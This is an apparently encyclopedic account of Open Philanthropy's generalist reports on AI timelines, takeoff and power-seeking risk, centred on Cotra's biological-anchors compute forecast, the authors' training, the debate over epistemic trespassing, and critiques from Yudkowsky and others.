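# Generalist analysts' reports on AI timelines, takeoff and power-seeking risk

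## The reports, their authors and their funder

Between 2020 and 2023, four researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, published seven long reports on the future of artificial intelligence. They wanted to know when AI might be able to transform the world economy, how quickly the change would happen once it began, how large it could be, and whether AI systems might take power away from people. The reports draw on neuroscience, the price history of computer chips, growth economics, the history of technology and analytic philosophy. Most of the authors had not trained in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, and none had made a research career in it.

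Such writers are generalist analysts, researchers who work on questions outside the field they trained in. They rely on general skills, such as estimating quantities from limited data, building simple models, reading a literature quickly and analysing arguments. Machine-learning researchers, economists, philosophers and forecasters have since criticised the seven reports, and several years of measurements are now relevant to some of the forecasts. The criticisms and measurements provide a fair amount of evidence about which skills the authors used and whether those skills were enough.

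### Why a grantmaker wanted its own answers

Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

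Open Philanthropy compares causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how much money already goes to it, and how much difference more money would make. Lead poisoning is recorded as causing around a million deaths a year, but there was no equivalent figure for advanced AI, because it depended on the behaviour of machines that did not exist. Open Philanthropy had still funded work on AI risk since 2015, and in 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, as *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* recounts.

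In April 2019 Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, announced a new function tentatively called "worldview investigations". Open Philanthropy used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Staff would identify the debatable views that drove the choice of causes, such as the 2036 claim, examine the arguments for and against them, and write up the results so that outsiders could criticise them. Karnofsky said the organisation would consider it a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's own views. The findings mattered for the budget because, as Davidson (2021) explained in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the larger and sooner the impact of AI, the stronger the case for spending on it.

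Joe Carlsmith joined the team in 2019 and later led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls wanting a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff or their advisers to be able to follow the big picture, and either come to agree with it or point out the mistake. The model was GiveWell's public analyses of charities that hand out malaria nets. He says the team never expected most people to read the reports that way, but was betting that the possibility mattered.

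The funder deliberately hired generalists. Its plan for 2018 gave priority to recruiting "generalist Research Analyst candidates", and by December of that year it had taken on five full-time research staff. The work proved harder than planned. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky repeated a passage from the previous year's review, which said that the questions drew on several fields without matching the methods of any one, so analysts had to get up to speed on multiple literatures "while realizing they will never be truly expert in any of them". They also had to spend a lot of time getting feedback from specialists and constantly judge which sub-questions deserved depth. The team had begun with several questions about AI risk and cut them down to one, whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. In 2023 the funder sought outside challenges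 to its views more directly, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* lists $225,000 in prizes for considerations that could change its views on AI timelines and risk.

### Compute, FLOP and transformative AI

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. In training, a computer adjusts an AI model's internal numbers to fit a large set of examples. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need almost ten years to do that, and a thousand such chips working perfectly in parallel would need about three and a half days. FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine or, more loosely, a brain.

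An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP is a rise of three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold. Analysts use this scale because their uncertainty often spans orders of magnitude. Two defensible estimates of the compute that a brain performs can differ by a factor of a thousand, so the digits in front of the power of ten hardly matter.

Since 2016, the funder has used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level), used it to mean AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow at roughly 20–30% a year. The recent rate is about 3%, at which the economy doubles every 20 to 30 years; at 30% it would double every two or three. Other reports forecast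 "human-level AI" or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A probability for human-level AI does not carry over directly to transformative AI, or the reverse, because AI might match professionals some years before there were enough factories, power stations and laboratories for output to grow ten times faster.

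### The seven reports

Carlsmith recalls that an early slogan for the hypotheses under investigation was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He has since grouped the team's output under the slogan's four parts, and the table uses his grouping.

| Hypothesis | Report | Question | Method | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Carlsmith on brain computation (2020) | How much computing power would match a human brain? | Four separate ways of estimating it | More likely than not, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough |
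| Soon | Cotra on biological anchors (2020, draft) | When could a company or government afford to train transformative AI? | Compute requirements from biology, set against trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending | About 50% by 2050, about 80% by 2100 |
| Soon | Davidson on semi-informative priors (2021) | How likely is human-level AI, judged mainly by how other technologies developed? | Historical base rates | About 20% by 2100 |
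| Fast | Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023) | How long from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them? | Economic model centred on compute | Median of about three years |
| Big | Roodman on long-run growth (2020) | Where does the growth record of the last 12,000 years point? | Mathematical model calibrated to historical output | Explosive growth within a few decades, if the old pattern resumes |
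| Big | Davidson on explosive growth (2021) | Could AI push world growth to 30% a year? | Economic history and growth theory | At least 10% likely this century |
| Bad | Carlsmith on power-seeking AI (2021) | Will AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity? | Philosophical argument in steps, with a probability on each | About 5% by 2070 in the 2021 draft, over 10% in a later revision |

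Secondary accounts of Cotra's dates vary a little. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed her report at length, gives them as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. He also notes that the report is 169 pages long and that she labelled it informal.

In 2021 Davidson compared his own 20% probability of human-level AI by 2100 with his colleague Cotra's 80%, and remarked that the definitions behind the two numbers differ slightly. Slightly different definitions would not produce a factor of four. The larger reason is that the two chose different evidence, although both were generalists on the same team with the same encouragement to be explicit. Cotra built her forecast on the technical inputs to AI, while Davidson deliberately set most technical questions about AI aside and based his on the record of other technologies. Open Philanthropy says that it has no "institutional view"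 on AI and that its staff often disagree.

However, the analysts used and reviewed one another's work. Cotra's forecast uses Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power. Davidson's growth report largely assesses Roodman's model, and was written partly to check whether ordinary economic forecasting gave grounds for dismissing Cotra's dates. In the acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Cotra for extensive guidance, Roodman for an in-depth review and Carlsmith for comments. Agreement among these reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent analysts would be.

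### What the authors had studied

Of the four, Cotra fits the description "trained outside machine learning" least well. She has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the funder as a research analyst in July 2016, according to Coefficient Giving. The degree gave her a background in computing, though it fell far short of research training. Her other projects at the funder ranged from the social value of an extra home in San Francisco to whether cage-free housing is better for hens. She led its technical AI safety programme in 2024. She is now on the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, where she assesses the risk of people losing control of advanced AI, according to METR's staff page.

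Tom Davidson has a first-class master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and worked as a data scientist at a startup, according to Lawfare's author page. That job may have involved some applied machine learning, but nothing on record suggests he did machine learning research. His reports contain many equations, reflecting his training in physics. He later worked as a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute and then at Forethought, a small research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

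Carlsmith has the least technical background of these analysts. He has a bachelor's degree from Yale and a doctorate from Oxford, both in philosophy, according to Open Philanthropy's staff page. That makes him close to a specialist for the report on power-seeking, which is mostly argument, but an outsider to both neuroscience and computer science, which the report on the brain needs. He left the funder in autumn 2025 for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Forethought's page on him, he works there on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave.

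David Roodman studied mathematics at Harvard and had spent many years working on the statistics of economic data, including a long period at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. His report contains no machine learning, so his lack of training in it hardly matters. Of the four, he probably had the past work best suited to his topic. In 2025 he was still a senior adviser at the funder.

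### Judging outside one's field

These authors might be accused of what is usually called epistemic trespassing, a term from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018, printed in the journal *Mind* in 2019) defines trespassers as thinkers who are competent to judge well in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack that competence. His stock example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

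Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert in it as someone with enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Many questions belong to several fields, and he calls these hybridized. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, since palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all hold part of the evidence. Another is the date of transformative AI. An economist who names a date lacks expertise in machine learning, and a machine-learning professor who names one lacks expertise in the economics of chip spending, so both are trespassing on Ballantyne's terms.

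Ballantyne objects to how the trespasser forms the belief. Someone who knows she lacks relevant evidence or skills from another field has learned that her method of forming a view was unreliable, which gives her a reason to be less confident even if her conclusion happens to be true. She can still look into the question, because Ballantyne distinguishes investigating, which he thinks can be fine for an outsider, from holding confident opinions. He also worries about the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to be poor at noticing how little they know.

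A trespasser could keep her confidence if she had good reason to think the other field contains nothing relevant, or that her own evidence already settles the question. Ballantyne thinks trespassers rarely have either reason in an ongoing interdisciplinary dispute. The defence that applies to generalists is that their skills transfer, which Ballantyne assesses using experiments. In one, schoolboys shot a BB gun at an underwater target. Those who had first heard an explanation of how light bends at the surface adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, so what they learned transferred between nearly identical tasks. In another, people who had solved a puzzle told as a medical story failed to solve one with the same structure told as a military story.

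From this research he draws conditions under which skill in one field might justify a claim in another. The outsider should have a track record of good judgement in the new field, or reason to believe that its problems share their deep structure with the old ones. She also needs rich background knowledge, because advice such as "consider both sides" is useless to someone who does not know what the other side would say. Even if her skills transfer, she still has to gather the evidence. For a forecaster of transformative AI, the track record is the hardest condition to meet, because the event has never happened and there are no past forecasts to check.

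Ballantyne's work does not fit the Open Philanthropy authors perfectly. His trespassers are experts in some field, and he sets aside people with no special expertise. An analyst with a first degree and a few years of varied projects falls somewhere in between. Such a person lacks evidence and skills at least as much as Pauling did, but does not have the prestige of a Nobel Prize. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) offers a rival diagnosis that centres on prestige. On this view, trespassing is wrong because it abuses authority over novices, who cannot easily tell when an expert has stopped speaking from expertise. A report with the name of a multi-billion-dollar funder on it has some authority of that kind, whatever its author's degree.

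Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders can claim the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking expert opinion, and the shape of the experts' debate, very seriously while deliberating.

Ballantyne accepts some ways of working across fields. Scholars can become experts in the other field as well, or answer only the narrower questions that their own field can settle. They can also claim only that if the other field shows one thing, something else follows. Much of Davidson's growth report takes this conditional form. He argues that if AI systems can replace human workers in most jobs, standard growth models often predict explosive growth. The conditional protects him less than it would protect an economist, because the inference from replacing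 workers to explosive growth is economics, which was not his field either.

Ballantyne's preferred remedy is collaboration. If a colleague from the other field tests an outsider's answer and finds it sound, the outsider's belief becomes more reasonable. The funder did pursue this. Several growth economists commented on Davidson's drafts, and Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate in computer science and had worked at OpenAI, helped Cotra. Ballantyne acknowledges but does not resolve the problem that an outsider has trouble telling whether her collaborator's views are typical of the field. Christiano ran a nonprofit devoted to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and a machine-learning researcher without that commitment might have questioned different parts of Cotra's model.

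## How the biological-anchors model forecasts a date

In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive by estimating how much computation the human brain performs. They then extrapolated the falling price of computer chips to find the year when a machine as powerful as a brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. Ajeya Cotra told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that this method left out the biggest cost, which is finding the program that would make such a machine useful. In machine learning, developers find the program by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model.

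In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a company or government could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were working across the economy. She used that year as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive. She told Filan that it could come sooner, for instance from several specialised models working together, or later, if developers had the computation but lacked the data.

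Her model has four inputs:

- the FLOP that training would take with the algorithms of 2020
- the rate at which better algorithms reduce that number
- the number of FLOP a dollar buys in each year
- the number of dollars a developer will spend on one training run

Multiplying a developer's budget by FLOP per dollar gives the computation it can afford. The forecast date is the year when that amount overtakes the shrinking amount needed to train transformative AI. Most of Cotra's work went into estimating this training requirement, which is also the source of most of the uncertainty, since her estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

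### The speed of the brain

The estimate starts with the brain because the brain already does what a transformative model would have to do. Cotra took the brain's computing speed from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which assumes that the right software already exists.

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computation it takes to match the brain. The mechanistic method counts the brain's parts. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, and each one handles a signal roughly once a second. If imitating a signal takes one to ten FLOP, the total is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The functional method takes a piece of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. For an upper limit, he used the brain's energy supply of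 about 20 watts and the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit of information. Finally, he compared how quickly signals travel between neurons with how quickly computers move data.

He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough for the task, and put the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. He relied on the neuroscience literature and on interviews with neuroscientists and other experts, and spent much of his effort looking for computation that the synapse count would miss. Some could happen inside neurons, but the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. Cotra told Filan that she was generally happy to adopt his conclusions, but that people's reactions to this kind of argument would "vary a ton".

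Cotra then asked how 2020 designs compared with the brain. People tend to build things less efficiently than evolution does. Eyes are smaller than cameras and cheaper to make for their sharpness. Solar panels turn more sunlight into energy than leaves do, but cost far more to manufacture. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. From evidence like this, Cotra judged that 2020 architectures were a couple of orders of magnitude worse than the brain. She then reduced that gap by one order of magnitude, because a transformative model would not need to do everything a person can. Her median estimate was therefore 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the speed of the brain.

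### From running a model to training it

That figure is the cost of running the model for one subjective second, the time it takes a model to process as much as a person takes in during one second. For a language model this is three or four words of text. To get from there to the cost of training, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. K × Pᵅ is the number of data points that training takes. She estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8 from the behaviour of existing models, so the data needed grows a little more slowly than the model. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much a model has to process, in subjective seconds, before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

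Cotra derived the number of parameters from the model's computing speed in FLOP per second. Networks of the time performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each output, and she expected a model working at human speed to produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Her central value was about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

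Cotra's own small example shows the formula at work. Suppose a developer wants a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model between a bee and a mouse in brain size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. Training comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, which she offered as the reason nobody had done it. (The formula as she printed it has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but her answer is the correct one for 3 billion.)

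Cotra called horizon length her "biggest source of uncertainty" and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. The case for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learned. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, for example, played the equivalent of 7,000 years. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that developers would probably get there by meta-learning, or training a model to be good at learning. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so trainers might also need episodes of months or years to see which of two models learns better.

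There were also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. Human raters can reward a promising step without waiting for its result. Developers might train models on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. The Dota system, for example, beat people at games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about two minutes. Cotra found that much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she consulted came from different intuitions on this point.

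### The six anchors

Cotra set up six hypotheses about what the training requirement resembles, each with its own probability distribution. The table gives each distribution's median and the weight she assigned to it.

| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
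| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-scale network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-scale network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
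| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

Some later summaries differ from her text. The visual guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, and some of its medians also differ.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. That was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft player. Cotra doubted that machines could learn from so little, since GPT-3 had processed about a hundred human lifetimes of reading and was still much less useful than a person at most language work. She raised the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and called the size of the adjustment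 "somewhat arbitrary".

She then set the probability of needing less than 10²³ FLOP to zero in every distribution and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and if ten or a hundred times as much computation were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would probably have bought that much already. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, moving its median to 10²⁸ FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. The others barely changed.

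For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation performed by all nervous systems over about 600 million years. She assumed that the typical ancestor was a creature like a nematode worm, performing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra believed that researchers could do better than evolution, for instance by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability. She didn't lower the median to reflect this, as an "easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed, such as that needed to simulate the DNA of early animals.

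The genome anchor rests on the fact that evolution searched over genomes rather than specifying a brain connection by connection. The human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, and if a model needed only that many parameters, it would also need far less data. Cotra was sceptical, because such a model would perform millions of FLOP per parameter where existing ones performed 1 to 100. She also reran the video-game example with as many parameters as would fit in a mouse's genome, and got a training cost of about $2 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn like this, which she counted as evidence against the anchor.

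The remaining anchors apply the formula directly to short, medium and long horizons. For a medium horizon of about nine hours, her central values give roughly 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. That is several times the 3 × 10³⁴ median from her full calculation, which draws each input from a wide distribution.

Cotra set the weights by estimating how likely it was that a given amount of computation, or less, would be enough. She put 90% on the evolution anchor or less computation, and 80% on the long-horizon network or less. The three anchors that required the least computation got 35% between them, and the medium horizon, which she considered the most likely, got 30%. The long horizon got 15% and evolution got 10%. The remaining 10% went to "none of these", in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She thought that 25% would also be defensible for "none of these", but could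 not see how anyone would defend 50%. She acknowledged that the weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person.

### Falling requirements and rising budgets

All of these figures hold for the algorithms of 2020. To estimate how quickly better algorithms would reduce them, Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They rebuilt leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Similarly, the computation that software needed to solve one type of optimisation problem halved every 13 months over 21 years.

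Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, which is slower than the rate Hernandez and Brown had found. They had measured progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat, whereas nobody can optimise directly for a transformative model that does not exist yet. She also thought that such a model might depend on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, all of which would need progress. As a second source for the rate, she used Christiano's summary of an older study by Katja Grace, which she chose not to examine in detail herself. She capped the total reduction in the requirement at between two and five orders of magnitude.

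Cotra told readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress, had not reviewed the literature systematically, and expected many of them to want different assumptions. Her adjustment, which rested on reasonable arguments but no additional data, slowed the measured rate of progress by at least a third, and by more than half for some anchors.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude. She assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, which grows 3% a year in the model. She based the 1% share on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

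### One anchor worked through to a year

These inputs are enough to calculate a date. The table uses the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement, which is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020. This requirement halves every two years and can fall by at most a factor of 1,000.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Spending on one run | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
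| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 2 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the required computation is more than ten million times what the developer can buy, and in 2040 it is about six times. The requirement stops falling in 2040, spending reaches 1% of output about two years later, and the developer can buy enough computation in about 2044. The same arithmetic gives 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short horizon, 2043 for the genome, 2063 for the long horizon and 2078 for evolution. These years are slightly too early for the anchors that require the most computation, because the calculation stops progress abruptly at each ceiling, while Cotra let it slow gradually. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*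 reports that the evolution anchor on its own does not reach 50% until about 2090.

In this example, Cotra's guess about the ceiling affected the medium-horizon date more than her guess about the halving time. If she had kept the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown and the same ceiling, the date would still be 2044. The requirement would reach its minimum earlier, but budgets would not be large enough to meet it until 2044.

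Carlsmith's brain estimate has a much larger effect. Cotra noted that each extra order of magnitude in a model's speed adds about two orders of magnitude to the training requirement, because a faster model also has more parameters and so needs more data. The medium-horizon date would move from 2044 to about 2037 if the brain's speed were ten times lower than Carlsmith estimated, and to about 2059 if it were ten times higher. An error of that size is well within his uncertainty.

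### The forecast

The full model uses whole distributions instead of medians. For each year, it calculates the probability that someone can afford to train a transformative model by then as the share of the combined distribution that lies below the affordable amount of computation. Epoch AI's summary gives about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050. Cotra rounded the median year from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

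The curve flattens near 80% because she assigned ten percentage points to "none of these", and much of the remaining gap comes from parts of the evolution and long-horizon anchors that stay out of reach even when every ceiling has been hit. She thought the curve was too high for the near future, when regulation or other bottlenecks could cause delays, and too low for the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she described the numbers as "very much in flux".

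### The skills behind it

Most of this is back-of-the-envelope estimation. Cotra broke a question she could not answer directly into quantities she could bound, gave each a range, and multiplied them. The formula needs only school mathematics, although she used a computer program to combine the distributions. She and Carlsmith took their facts from the literature in neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and machine learning, which they read as outsiders, and from Carlsmith's interviews with experts.

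The machine-learning judgements depended heavily on advice. Cotra wrote that the report "emerged from discussions" with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who was then leading research at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. She added that the conclusions were her own and that readers should not take them as either man's views. The two advisers had experience of training large models, which she did not. But the experts she spoke to disagreed about the horizon length, the input she was least sure of. To reflect this, she spread 65% of her probability over three ranges of horizon. Critics later concentrated on the anchors themselves and on whether brains are a useful guide to the computation needed for training.

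### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022, about two years after finishing the draft, Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Her median forecast for transformative AI had moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, up from 15%, and a 60% chance by 2050.

Several of her reasons concerned the training requirement. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could then speed up its own improvement. This was a lower bar than she had pictured in 2020. Programmers doing AI research can also often see within minutes or hours whether an idea works. She had therefore become less convinced that developers would need meta-learning, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. This moved probability towards the anchors that require less training computation.

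She had also assumed that spending and research would follow their trends regardless of what AI achieved. In the update, she allowed that useful AI might attract more investment and help with the research, an effect Davidson was then modelling in detail. Meanwhile, models had kept improving as developers scaled them up, sometimes faster than she had expected.

One reason was a correction. She had based the 2020 price of computation on the public rental price of a 2018 chip, although newer chips were about to appear and large companies pay less. She concluded that her starting figure for computation per dollar should have been nearly ten times higher. In the medium-horizon example, that change alone moves the date from 2044 to 2040. A hardware specialist would probably have caught the mistake in the draft. The correction accounts for only part of the ten-year shift. The rest came from changes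 in her views about what transformative AI requires and how developers would train it. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gave the range of the debate as the late 2020s to the 2040s, and her revised median is towards the later part of that range.

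## What AI researchers objected to in the biological-anchors model

Cotra's 2022 revision changed her date but kept her method, and most of her critics objected to the method. Few of the prominent critics were working machine-learning researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and he works on theory rather than building models. Nostalgebraist is a pseudonymous blogger who devised the "logit lens", a way to read a language model's provisional predictions from its middle layers. Marius Hobbhahn was doing a doctorate in machine learning when he wrote his critique in 2022, and later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. David Roodman was Cotra's colleague at the funder. David Schneider-Joseph objected in a 2026 blog comment.

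### Comparing brains with machines

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky discusses an earlier forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for the first but nothing for the other two, and not knowing either is enough to spoil the forecast.

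Yudkowsky's main objection rests on an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts, because we know how bodies burn food and how chips use electricity, and can see that the comparison is useless. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing them looks reasonable only because we know so little about how either one does it. In his phrase, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". In his view, counting the computation of evolution instead of a single brain, or of training instead of running, changes the biological quantity but keeps the same bad comparison. Nor did he think Cotra's use of six anchors helped, since combining several estimates based on a faulty method does not fix the method.

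Karnofsky, who had commissioned this kind of work, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as machines used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and was starting to see and recognise speech as it neared the brain's power. He thought computation roughly met those conditions. This is a good answer to the charge that the brain figure is irrelevant, but it is weaker on how accurate the figure should be, because performance can rise with computation for a long time without reaching human level anywhere near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. One reader argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the burden lay on Cotra to connect them. Karnofsky answered that this difference does not refute the guess that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did.

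In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that people had pointed out to him but still found the method useful. The core of what he called "bounding" is the guess that if a developer could afford to build transformative AI by a known, wasteful route, somebody would probably have built it by then, either that way or more cheaply. Cotra had said this in the report, in a section on what happens if the technology arrives by a different path. She thought it made her probabilities too low in principle, but she set other considerations against it, such as a general burden of proof on surprising claims, and ended by treating her numbers as a rough central estimate.

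Yudkowsky had anticipated the bounding argument and rejected its premise, because he suspected that the known route would not work at all. He expected the performance of a GPT design scaled up to brain size to level off at around what GPT-4 would do. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would be a strong contender, given decades to refine it. Their dispute therefore depended on a technical question about large neural networks. Neither man was a practitioner, and practitioners disagreed about the answer.

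Yudkowsky also partly gave up one of his arguments within the essay. His imagined opponent from Open Philanthropy objects that if the anchors tell us nothing, they cannot also be predictably too high. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and split his claim in two, arguing that the method is uninformative and, separately, that its dates are too late on his own view of AI. The second claim rests on intuitions that he did not turn into a model. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, the closest he came to giving a number was an even-odds bet on 2030, which he did not make entirely seriously.

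### New methods and the halving rate

Yudkowsky expected a change of method to make the calculation obsolete well before 2050, because people look for the cheapest and quickest route and three decades is a long time in a busy field. Cotra's model already allowed for better algorithms by steadily halving the computation that a task requires. Yudkowsky challenged this assumption by applying it to the past. If better algorithms only halve the requirement every two or three years, programmers limited to the techniques of 2006 should be able to match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times the computation. They should also be able to build a program that plays Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation DeepMind used for AlphaGo, its champion-beating program of 2016.

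The idea that a large enough computing budget could make up for missing algorithms would seem absurd to anyone who remembered the field in 2006. Networks of more than a few layers did not train properly then, because the signal that tells early layers how to adjust either faded or blew up on the way back through the network, so extra computation helped very little. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, where the winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 separate models. The team did not train one big model instead because nobody then had a reliable way to turn more computation into better results.

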